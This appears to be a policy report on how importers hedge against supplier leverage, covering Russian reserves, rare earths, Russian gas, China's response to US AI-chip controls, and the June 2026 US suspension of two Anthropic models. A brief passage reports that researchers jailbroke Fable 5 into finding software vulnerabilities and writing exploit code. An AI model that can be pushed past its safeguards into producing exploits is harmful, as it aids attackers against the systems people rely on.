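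Much of this business moved into euros, which turned out to be a poor hedge. In 2022 the EU joined the United States in freezing Russia's reserves, and Russia lost the use of most of the more than $600 billion it held. It could still use its gold, worth $130 billion to $140 billion, and its yuan, 16% or 17% of the total, which together made up somewhat more than a third of the reserves. An importer that replaced American AI chips with European ones could be cut off in the same way if Brussels and Washington later acted together.

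Turkey, a NATO member, reacted to much milder pressure. American senators threatened it with sanctions in 2017 for buying Russian weapons, and in 2018 the Trump administration sanctioned two Turkish ministers over the detention of an American pastor. Turkey bought about 300 tonnes of gold between 2017 and 2020, but had little success moving its trade away from the dollar. A central bank can buy gold by itself, but foreign companies and their banks have to agree to be paid in a different currency.

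Governments friendly to the United States complained more than they hedged. When the United States left the Iran deal, French and German ministers called for more independence from the dollar. Britain, France and Germany then set up a company called Instex to handle trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction before closing in 2023. McDowell thinks European interest in independence from the dollar faded after 2022 because this time Washington imposed sanctions jointly with Europe.

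None of this has displaced the dollar, which accounted for 51% of payments by value through Swift in June 2026, against less than 3% for the yuan. Swift's *A year of shared progress* (2025) reports that traffic on its network grew by double digits that year, despite the exclusions.

### China's rare-earth squeeze on Japan

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that manufacturers use in small quantities in products such as electric motor magnets. China mined 98% of the world's supply in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72%. In September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. Reports soon followed that China had halted shipments to Japan, although Beijing denied ordering an embargo. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025)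 finds that world prices rose 10-fold for some elements and 45-fold for others.

Japanese industry coped better than those prices suggest. Many manufacturers had stocks, although they hesitated to use them in case no more arrived. Santoku, a rare-earth company, had kept a year's supply of magnet-grinding waste for recycling, and its customers asked it to build that up to two years' supply rather than use it. Magnet makers learned to use less dysprosium, one of the scarcer rare earths. In 2011 a Japanese state agency and the trading company Sojitz agreed to put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company, whose processing plant in Malaysia began production in 2013.

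Japan adjusted quickly but remained dependent on China for rare earths. The immediate adjustment fits fairly well with the view of Human Progress, a website that favours free markets, that the episode shows how innovation and new suppliers quickly undermine this kind of leverage. But over the following decade, China's share of Japanese rare-earth imports fell only from about 90% to about 60%, and Japan still bought nearly all its dysprosium and other heavy rare earths there. Worldwide, China still controls about 60% of mining and 90% of processing. Importers' adjustments after the first squeeze did not enable them to withstand a second. When China restricted exports again in April 2025, in response to American tariffs, Ford and Suzuki had to halt some car production within two months.

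One reason is that China abolished its export quotas in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. Prices had already fallen a long way by then. The American mine at Mountain Pass, which had reopened to compete with China, soon closed because its owner was bankrupt. It resumed work in 2018 with a Chinese company as a minority shareholder. Lynas survived with help from its Japanese lenders. A supplier can therefore undermine its customers' hedging by restoring supply, because the alternatives then lose money.

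### How the squeeze redirected innovation

Alfaro and colleagues investigated whether manufacturers also learned to use rare earths more sparingly. They gave each industry an exposure score, equal to the sum over all the elements of

*r* × *k*,

where *r* is how much of an element the industry needs, directly or through its suppliers, and *k* is how hard the element is to replace, from 0 (perfect substitutes exist) to 100 (none do). Suppose two industries each need 3 units of rare earths. One needs 2 units of an element with a *k* of 90 and 1 unit of an element with a *k* of 30, so it scores 210. The other needs 1 unit of the first and 2 of the second, so it scores 150 and should suffer less.

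The study then compared how more and less exposed industries changed after 2010, using data from 2002 to 2018. It used a language model to identify patents on using rare earths more efficiently or replacing them. It also accounted for each industry's total patenting, so a general boom in an industry such as electric cars would not look like a response to the squeeze.

Outside China, an industry whose exposure was one standard deviation higher produced 7.4% more of these patents after 2010. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, or about 3% more after eight years. China's own exposed industries showed no significant change on either measure. In one patent, a South Korean company described a position sensor without a rare-earth magnet and gave the recent rise in prices as its reason.

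These estimates compare industries with each other, so they don't show that importing countries gained overall. To estimate the total effect, Alfaro and colleagues built a model of world trade. In it, other countries lose heavily if technology stays the same, but innovation offsets almost all of the loss. The surge in patents ended after 2015, once China had lifted its restrictions, which again suggests that much of the hedging lasted only as long as the pressure did.

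Importers can hedge without finding a new supplier by using less of a scarce input. AI developers can similarly find ways to train a model with fewer operations. This could weaken compute governance even if every chip stayed under oversight, because a fixed threshold for training operations covers fewer of the capable models as training becomes more efficient.

### Europe and Russian gas

Russia stopped supplying gas to Ukraine in January 2006 during a dispute over prices, and EU countries further along the pipelines ran short for a few days. In January 2009 a similar dispute halted all Russian gas through Ukraine for about two weeks. Bulgaria and Slovakia, which had almost no other source, had to ration gas to industry.

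Europe nevertheless remained dependent. Russia supplied roughly 40% of EU gas imports in 2006, about a third in 2010 and about 45% in 2021, according to official figures. The dip around 2010 had more to do with a recession and cheap liquefied natural gas (LNG), which arrives by ship, than with any plan to move away from Russian gas. Part of the later rise came from Britain leaving the EU, because Britain imported a lot of gas but little of it from Russia.

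Europe kept buying Russian pipeline gas partly because it usually cost less than LNG. Europe also needed more imports because its own production was falling. Germany, the largest customer, had suffered little in 2009, and many Germans saw Ukraine as the unreliable link. The Nord Stream pipeline, which opened in 2011, brought Russian gas to Germany directly under the Baltic Sea. It protected Germany from disputes between Russia and Ukraine but made it more dependent on Russia itself. In 2015 Germany let Gazprom, the Russian state-controlled gas company, take over the country's largest gas storage site.

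Some countries with fewer alternatives did more. Lithuania bought all its gas from Gazprom until it opened a floating LNG terminal in late 2014. Gazprom had already cut its price by about a fifth that spring. A better alternative has the same effect in the model by Clayton and his co-authors. EU rules adopted after the 2009 crisis also required many pipelines to be able to carry gas in both directions, a fairly cheap precaution that later let western countries supply eastern ones.

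The EU's dependence on Russian gas fell substantially only after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia cut off Poland and Bulgaria in April 2022, when they refused to pay in roubles, and by early September it had stopped all deliveries through Nord Stream. Wholesale gas prices, which had been around €20 per megawatt-hour before 2021, briefly exceeded €300. Europe used less gas and bought more from Norway and the United States. Russia's share of EU gas imports fell to about 15% in 2023, rose to 19% in 2024 and fell to about 13% in 2025.

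Much of that fall came from Europe replacing gas it had already lost, not from hedging. Its governments spent hundreds of billions of euros to shield households and companies from high prices. They had seen the risk in 2006 and 2009 but mostly chose not to pay for protection against it.

### What made the response large or small

Importers don't always respond strongly when a supplier uses its power. The gas stoppages of 2006 and 2009 ended within days or weeks, and Europe soon went back to buying as before. China's rare-earth restrictions lasted about five years, and Russia faced tightening sanctions from 2014. Those longer pressures led to new mines, more efficient products and a different mix of reserves. A short interruption to AI services may likewise change little, while a ban on chip sales that lasts for years gives importers much more reason to adapt.

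Threats alone led countries to hedge when hedging was cheap. Russia built SPFS more than seven years before the country needed the system, and Turkey bought gold after a few warnings. Both could keep using the foreign system while they prepared to lose it. The closest equivalent for an AI importer is to keep copies of open-weight models and enough computers to run them. Building a rival to Nvidia would cost far more, so a threat is less likely to make an importer do it.

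The price of substitutes also helps to explain why manufacturers adapted to the rare-earth squeeze while gas buyers did not switch. Many products contain so little of these elements that a company could redesign a part without changing the whole product, whereas Europe would have had to pay more for LNG every year. AI chips are more like gas in this respect, because they make up much of a data centre's cost and an inferior chip raises the cost of everything that runs on it.

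Europe could also replace Russian gas quickly because other countries had already built most of what it needed. American plants were already exporting liquefied natural gas (LNG), and Germany opened its first LNG terminal in December 2022, less than a year after the invasion, by hiring a ship that could turn the liquid back into gas. Rare-earth processing had no such spare capacity, and China still dominated it fifteen years after the first squeeze. Advanced AI chips are closer to rare earths in this respect.

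AI chips become outdated quickly, so stockpiling them is less useful than stockpiling gold or rare earths. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a chip stored for four years provides only a quarter of the computing power that the same money would then buy. Ageing also makes a ban on new sales more like remote disablement, though the effect is slower. After five years of such a ban, an importer that normally replaces a fifth of its chips each year would have only outdated chips.

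But because chips age, an importer can change suppliers more easily once a good alternative exists. If the same importer bought all its replacements from a second supplier, the first supplier's share of its installed base would fall from 100% to 40% in three years. Dependence on AI chips could therefore last for years and then fall quickly, whereas contracts and pipelines may tie a gas importer to one supplier for decades.

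How much an importer hedges also depends on who bears the losses from a cut-off. European energy companies chose most of Europe's gas suppliers, but they would not bear the full cost of a national shortage. In the earlier example, hedging was worthwhile once the annual chance of a cut-off exceeded 1 / (0.6 × *L*), where *L* is the loss. If a shortage would cost the country 20 but the energy company only 4, hedging would be worthwhile for the country once that chance exceeded about 8%, but for the company only once it exceeded about 42%.

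Japan narrowed this gap by putting public money into Lynas, and kept supporting the company when prices fell. Private cloud companies buy many of the world's AI chips, and like Europe's energy companies, they have an incentive to choose whichever reliable supplier is cheapest today. Unless a government pays the difference, they will probably hedge less than their country's exposure justifies.

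## China: fear of shutdown, denied supply or industrial policy

China's government helps companies pay for domestic chips, and since 2025 it has also told them to avoid American chips they would prefer, citing remote shutdown as one of its concerns. This is close to what critics of shutdown powers predict. But China was building its own chip industry years before it raised this concern, and the United States had repeatedly refused to sell it advanced chips.

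The timing of China's hedging helps to separate the three causes. If industrial policy drives the hedging, it should start before any American restriction and continue when Washington relaxes one. If denied supply drives it, it should grow each time sales are refused and weaken when they resume. Fear of shutdown can explain only what China did after its officials had heard of the idea. American research groups proposed chips with expiring licences in early 2024, and a Chinese regulator publicly raised the remote shutdown of Nvidia's chips in July 2025.

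### Chip policy before October 2022

China set up its national chip fund in 2014. A year later, its industrial plan Made in China 2025 set targets for making more of the country's chips at home, and in 2018 Huawei announced its Ascend line of AI chips. American pressure added a second motive when Washington restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and cut it off from foreign chipmakers in 2020. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) dates Chinese chipmakers' rush for self-sufficiency from the 2019 restrictions.

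None of this stopped Chinese AI companies from buying Nvidia's chips. In mid-2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had held about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls. He was arguing for more freedom to export and didn't date or define the figure, so it is only a rough guide. Even if the true share was 80%, Chinese AI developers still depended on one American supplier after eight years of industrial policy. The policy had helped create companies that could later replace some of Nvidia's sales, but it hadn't persuaded many buyers to buy from them.

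### The first controls and the stockpiles

In October 2022 the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. The ban covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips, so Nvidia soon offered Chinese buyers versions with slower connections. Washington banned those too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which computes more slowly than the banned chips.

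Chinese companies stocked up between these steps. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Only about $1 billion of that was due for delivery that year, so most of the order was still outstanding when the October rule was issued. Reuters reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025, nearly as much as Nvidia's revenue from China in its previous financial year. Some of that was ordinary demand, because the Chinese developer DeepSeek had just released a popular model and companies wanted chips to run it.

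Fear of another sales ban explains these purchases much better than fear of disablement does, because a stockpile gives no protection if the supplier can shut down the stored chips.

Huawei stockpiled parts as well. CSIS reported in March 2025, citing government sources, that Huawei had used front companies to get around the American ban and that TSMC had made more than 2 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for its Ascend chips. Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025 used two dies, so that was enough for about a million chips. Part of what China counts as domestic supply therefore came from TSMC in Taiwan.

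### The H20 and the summons of Nvidia

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, although Nvidia had designed it to satisfy the earlier rules. It lifted the block in mid-July, and Nvidia then expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China, according to CTV News. Three things happened in the next two weeks:

- On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, warned that some foreign chips, devices and software might contain deliberate backdoors. It suggested that people in key confidential positions use domestic chips and operating systems.
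- On 23 July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".
- On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to hand over supporting documents.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the CAC's statement. The CAC mentioned serious security problems in Nvidia's chips without describing them, and noted that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking functions. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and for "remote shutdown" was already mature. The phrase "remote shutdown" comes from the translation in China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia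 over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The CAC did not name these experts or describe any test of an H20.

Of the CAC's claims, only the one about lawmakers is easy to confirm, since the Chip Security Act was already before Congress. The bill proposed location verification for future exports, but the CAC cited it as a reason to suspect remote shutdown in chips already on sale. Even if the unnamed experts were right that the technology was mature, that would not show it had been built into those chips. But American politicians had made the suspicion easier to believe. When Representative Foster introduced the House bill, he said that "we have the technical tools" to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands.

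Nvidia denied the charge the same day, telling the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that "would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". It repeated the denial in its August blog post. Chinese officials could not easily check this claim.

The summons was legally mild. According to Geopolitechs, it is not a penalty, and a company that refuses to fix a security problem risks a fine of at most 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. The CAC opened one into Micron, an American memory chip maker, on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. Nobody had accused Micron of building a remote switch. Even before the H20 dispute, then, Beijing could restrict an American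 chip supplier on security grounds without such an accusation.

### What Beijing told companies to buy

Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter it reported that August, according to Fortune (2025). The summons cannot explain this, because it came after the quarter ended on 27 July. The American block had been in force for most of the quarter. Nvidia left the H20 out of its forecast for the next quarter because of "geopolitical issues", but said sales of the chip could reach $5 billion if those issues eased.

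By September Beijing's objections had spread beyond the H20. Regulators banned China's biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, including the newer RTX Pro 6000D, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025). Nvidia had designed that chip to comply with American rules, and the CAC had not mentioned it in its July statement. In November Reuters reported that Beijing had told data centres built with state money to use only domestic AI chips.

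In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which can do more than six times as many calculations per second as the H20. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) reports that the first licence came in February 2026 and covered a small number of chips, subject to inspection in the United States and a 25% duty. By May Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 in China. Beijing's economic planning agency insisted on approving every purchase, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* explains.

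In July, Beijing relented a little and told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The companies had to explain why a domestic chip would not meet their needs. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said the aim was to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

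Deliveries remained small for months. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in mid-July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each that summer. The first shipments made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). The US allowed each approved company up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing wanted most of them to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

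Nvidia's sales to China of licensed chips from the H200's generation then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but in November the company announced that it was no longer shipping them. At $25,000 each, the price that Burga's figures imply for an H100, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips. The H200 costs more, so the real number was probably lower. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were meanwhile waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

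Washington does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. The November halt is harder to attribute because Nvidia gave no reason for it. Pressure in the United States may have contributed, since CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) describes heightened scrutiny of the company's China sales at the time.

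### Security fear or a convenient reason

It is reasonable to think the fear was real. The American government was studying ways to locate chips, members of Congress wanted to require them, and some American researchers had openly proposed remote disablement. American officials had voiced the same suspicion about Chinese cranes and cars. The intelligence ministry also aimed its advice at people who handle secrets, and the earlier threshold calculation suggested that such users are the most likely to be persuaded by suspicion alone.

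The case that security was mainly a justification rests on what Beijing did afterwards. A government that feared remote shutdown would worry most about chips already running in its banks and power grids. In its statement, the CAC asked for an explanation of the H20 but did not tell anyone to stop using it. When Beijing began to allow H200s, it asked companies whether a domestic chip could do the job, which protects Chinese chipmakers but does not show whether the H200 is safe. Keeping the chips in Hong Kong might protect data on the mainland, but it would not stop an American company from disabling them.

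The timing of the summons fits both security fears and industrial policy. It came eight days after the AI Action Plan mentioned location verification, which could have raised security fears. It also came about two weeks after Nvidia regained permission to sell the H20, when a government protecting its own chipmakers would need a reason to discourage purchases. If tracking had been the only concern, the regulator could have acted in May, when members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act.

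Pride and bargaining may have mattered too. Two American cabinet members, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick, had publicly called the H20 an outdated "fourth-generation" chip and argued that selling it would slow Huawei's growth. According to Geopolitechs, scepticism about the H20 in China increased sharply after those remarks. The two governments were also in trade talks, so a complaint about Nvidia gave Beijing something to concede later.

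Officials can believe a security risk is real and also find it useful for industrial policy. The Straits Times attributes the slow approval of the H200 both to concern that a flood of American chips could hold back the domestic industry and to a cybersecurity risk that Beijing had cited. The July easing suggests that protecting the industry mattered more. Chinese developers were short of computing power, so Beijing allowed some imports without announcing that the security question had been resolved. A government might accept a real risk when it needs chips badly enough, but a limit that depends on what domestic factories can supply looks more like industrial policy.

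That industrial policy is itself partly a hedge of the kind predicted by Clayton and his co-authors' model. Chinese purchases of 600,000 H200s would have taken orders and software development away from Huawei, and Washington could have stopped further sales at any time. Beijing could reason this way without fearing a remote shutdown, because Washington has already twice banned sales and then permitted them.

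### What the market shares measure

The research firm IDC reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips, measured by chips shipped, fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, up from somewhat more than 300,000, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

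Other estimates differ widely because they measure different things. The table uses IDC's 2025 figure from The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*; TrendForce's figures from Deng's (2026) *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*; and the brokerage Bernstein's figures from ABC News.

| Estimate | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 |
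|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Nvidia's share of AI chips shipped in China | 55% | 34% (first half) |
| Bernstein | Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market | About 40% | About 8% (forecast) |
| TrendForce | All foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market | 34% | 21% (forecast) |

For 2025, TrendForce's estimate for all foreign suppliers combined is well below IDC's estimate for Nvidia alone. Part of the drop from Huang's 95% to Bernstein's 8% comes from the change of method. In IDC's figures, Nvidia's share fell by 21 percentage points between 2025 and the first half of 2026.

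IDC also did not say which products make up Nvidia's 34%, or whether it counted the advanced B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Almost none of the chips can have been legally imported H200s, because hardly any had arrived by July. The 678,000 may therefore be mostly weaker models, plus an unknown number of smuggled chips.

Shares of chip shipments do not measure how much computing power a country has. Suppose a country buys 80 foreign chips and 20 domestic ones in the first year, and a foreign chip does four times as much work as a domestic one. The foreign chips provide 320 units of computing power and the domestic ones 20, for a total of 340. The next year it buys 40 foreign chips and 60 domestic ones. The foreign share of chips has fallen from 80% to 40%, but foreign chips still provide 160 of the 220 units added that year, or 73%. The country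 has also added 35% less computing power than the year before, even though the domestic share of chips has risen from 20% to 60%.

These shares also leave out older chips still running and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and they don't measure what companies use the chips for. Running a finished model can be split among many modest chips, while training a leading model needs thousands that work together reliably for weeks. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Nvidia kept its lead in such training even after Chinese suppliers had passed half of the market.

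### How much China can produce

Chinese chipmakers have not fully replaced the chips that Nvidia no longer sells. Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000 in the first half of 2026, which implies a drop of roughly 530,000 from about 1.21 million a year earlier. Huawei's shipments grew by fewer than 272,000. IDC's percentages imply total shipments of about 2 million chips in the first half of 2026, no faster than the 2025 pace of 4 million a year. Rui Ma of Tech Buzz China told ABC News in June that demand still exceeded supply, and a Shanghai export-control lawyer told Feng that domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

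The rush to buy H20s before the April ban also makes the decline since early 2025 look steeper. TechNode attributes Nvidia's fall to American restrictions on its supply. This is right for the most advanced chips, but by 2026 Beijing was also keeping out H200s that Washington had licensed.

Outsiders disagree about how many chips China can make by itself. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year, but IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped. Kessler may have underestimated Chinese factories, or Huawei may have used dies it had stockpiled from TSMC. The stockpile will run out, while the factories can keep producing within the limits on machines and memory that Rhodium described.

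The quality of Chinese chips is improving, however. Industry analysts told ABC News that Huawei's Ascend 950 series is by some measures roughly comparable to the H200. If so, China's best domestic chip is about level with an American design from two generations earlier, since Nvidia has moved on to Blackwell and then Rubin. Beijing could also refuse the H200 more easily than it could have in 2023.

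### What fear of disablement can explain

Most of China's hedging has an earlier or simpler explanation than a remote switch:

| Change | When | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| National chip fund and production targets | 2014–15 | Industrial policy |
| Rush by Chinese chipmakers to replace foreign suppliers | From 2019 | Denied supply, on top of industrial policy |
| Large orders for Nvidia chips that were still legal | 2023 and early 2025 | Fear of further sales bans, plus growing demand |
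| Warning to confidential users and summons of Nvidia | July 2025 | Security fear, or a reason to discourage purchases |
| Bans on buying permitted Nvidia chips | From September 2025 | Industrial policy, perhaps strengthened by security fear |
| Limits on the H200 | 2026 | Industrial policy, with security as a second stated reason |

Neither industrial policy nor denied supply alone would have been enough to move China to domestic chips. China had the policy before 2022, but its AI companies still bought from Nvidia. American export controls then gave Huawei customers who could no longer get the chips they preferred. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) also links Beijing's push for domestic chips to successive American controls. Once Huawei had a usable product, Beijing could turn down American chips even when Washington offered them.

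Fear of disablement may have made government offices and infrastructure operators more cautious, and it may have helped officials who already favoured domestic chips to win arguments. But it could have affected purchases only from about mid-2025, when denied supply and industrial policy were already affecting them, so China is weak evidence that a shutdown power alone drives importers away. The case does show that even a proposal to track chips can give a government a public reason to restrict American ones, whatever its private motives.

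Better evidence could separate the causes. If Beijing ordered banks and power companies to remove working H20s, fear of disablement would be the most likely reason, because industrial policy mainly concerns new purchases. A repeatable test in which the CAC found a hidden function would be stronger evidence still. Beijing's treatment of foreign chips with no Chinese substitute would also help, since a security fear should lead it to restrict them too, while a policy of protecting domestic producers should not. To separate industrial policy from denied supply, Washington would have to make a long-term promise of sales that Beijing believed. If China still limited its purchases, fear of a ban could not be the main reason.

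Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would allow a partial test of whether tracking matters separately from supply. If American licensing for China stays the same, a sudden drop in Chinese purchases of permitted chips after the act becomes law would suggest that it does. The comparison would work only if Beijing also left its own import limits unchanged, and it has changed them several times since the summer of 2025.

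## What dependent states did after the June 2026 model suspension

As far as anyone knows, the United States has never remotely shut down an AI chip in China, so the fear Beijing has stated is based on suspicion. In June 2026, companies and government agencies in allied countries lost access to two American AI models within one evening. Leaders there concluded, much as Beijing had, that they should depend less on American technology, but most of the programmes they cited had begun before the cut-off.

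### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

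According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June that barred every foreign national from both models. The bar applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, describes the directive as a private "is-informed" letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security. Such a letter lets the bureau tell one company that it needs a licence without first publishing a rule.

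Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded the shutdown with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic and not on the platforms (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

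The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic later attributed the government's concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government published no criteria that outsiders could use to judge the decision.

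The suspension cut off access to Fable 5 but did not disable any chips, so data centres abroad kept working as before. Anthropic's older models also stayed available. Fable 5 was only three days old, so foreign users who lost it were roughly back where they had been on 8 June. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model, but few organisations can have come to depend on it in that time.

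The directive was nevertheless legally new. Graylin and Rosenwasser call it the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train it. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that export specialists doubted the Commerce Department had the authority to issue it, because customers use a model remotely and nothing physically leaves the country. The department had long taken the same view of rented computing power and did not formally change that view until November.

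### How access returned

More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, at companies including Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Washington to drop the restrictions because they made it harder to find and fix software flaws. Access then came back in three steps:

1. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees.
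2. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.
3. On 1 July, 19 days after the directive, Fable 5 became available again worldwide. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over when its foreign security partners could have Mythos 5.

American organisations therefore regained the stronger model before foreign ones did. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also refuses more harmless requests. It promised the US government early access to future models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Foreign governments had no part in these terms, which now affect when their citizens can use a new model.

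Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. The Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. An importer estimating the risk of another cut-off therefore has to consider political disputes inside the United States as well as real security flaws.

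The risk extends beyond one company. Washington also asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

### What leaders said

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had one of the calmest reactions. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he told reporters in Ireland on 14 June, according to Fortune (2026), but he said countries would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify". Carney, who used to run the central banks of Canada and Britain, compared the episode to the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

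European officials were mainly offended that the order treated allies like adversaries. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). A related complaint on *Emergency Pod* was that Canadians could not use the models while the chips used to make such models could still go to China.

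Politicians outside government used stronger language. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, argued that others can unplug any infrastructure they control, according to Fortune (2026). The French MEP Christophe Grudler said the United States held "a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies", and the Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis warned of "digital colonization" in Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

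Europeans already had reasons to worry about a cut-off besides the rumour about the F-35 jet. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped providing services to the court itself. Nicolas Guillou, a judge at the court, has also been under American sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services, according to the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

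The council, an official advisory body, said the feared "kill switch" had become real. It still thought a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services, such as office software and cloud hosting, was unlikely. Sanctions had cut off particular people because of their work at the court, but the June directive affected ordinary companies in friendly countries that Washington had not accused of anything. It therefore gave far more importers reason to think they could be next.

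### What governments and companies changed

France took the clearest government action. According to Tom's Hardware, it announced that it would replace software from Palantir, an American data-analytics company, with a domestic product, and cited the suspension as a reason. A government can hardly choose such a replacement in a few days, so the suspension probably strengthened the case for a change that officials were already considering. The decision also doesn't give France a substitute for Fable 5.

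Some companies reacted more directly. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the software company Corridor, told The Verge that American companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign firms offering open-weight models. This is one executive's impression, without figures, but it suggests that American customers can lose trust in a supplier because of their own government's actions. CEPA, a Washington think tank, similarly asserts that European and Asian customers are turning to less erratic suppliers and that Chinese open models are an option.

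Most of the larger programmes were under way before 12 June:

| Measure | Timing | Connection to the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| British sovereign AI fund, £500 million | Launched in April 2026 | Predates it |
| EU Tech Sovereignty Package | 3 June 2026 | Predates it by nine days |
| British AI hardware plan, £1.1 billion | June 2026 | Announced at about the same time, so planned earlier |
| French replacement of Palantir | June 2026 | France cited it |
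| EU call for seven AI "gigafactories" | 30 July 2026 | The legal framework dates from early 2026 |
| EU technology investment fund, €50 billion | Still a proposal in November 2026 | None established |

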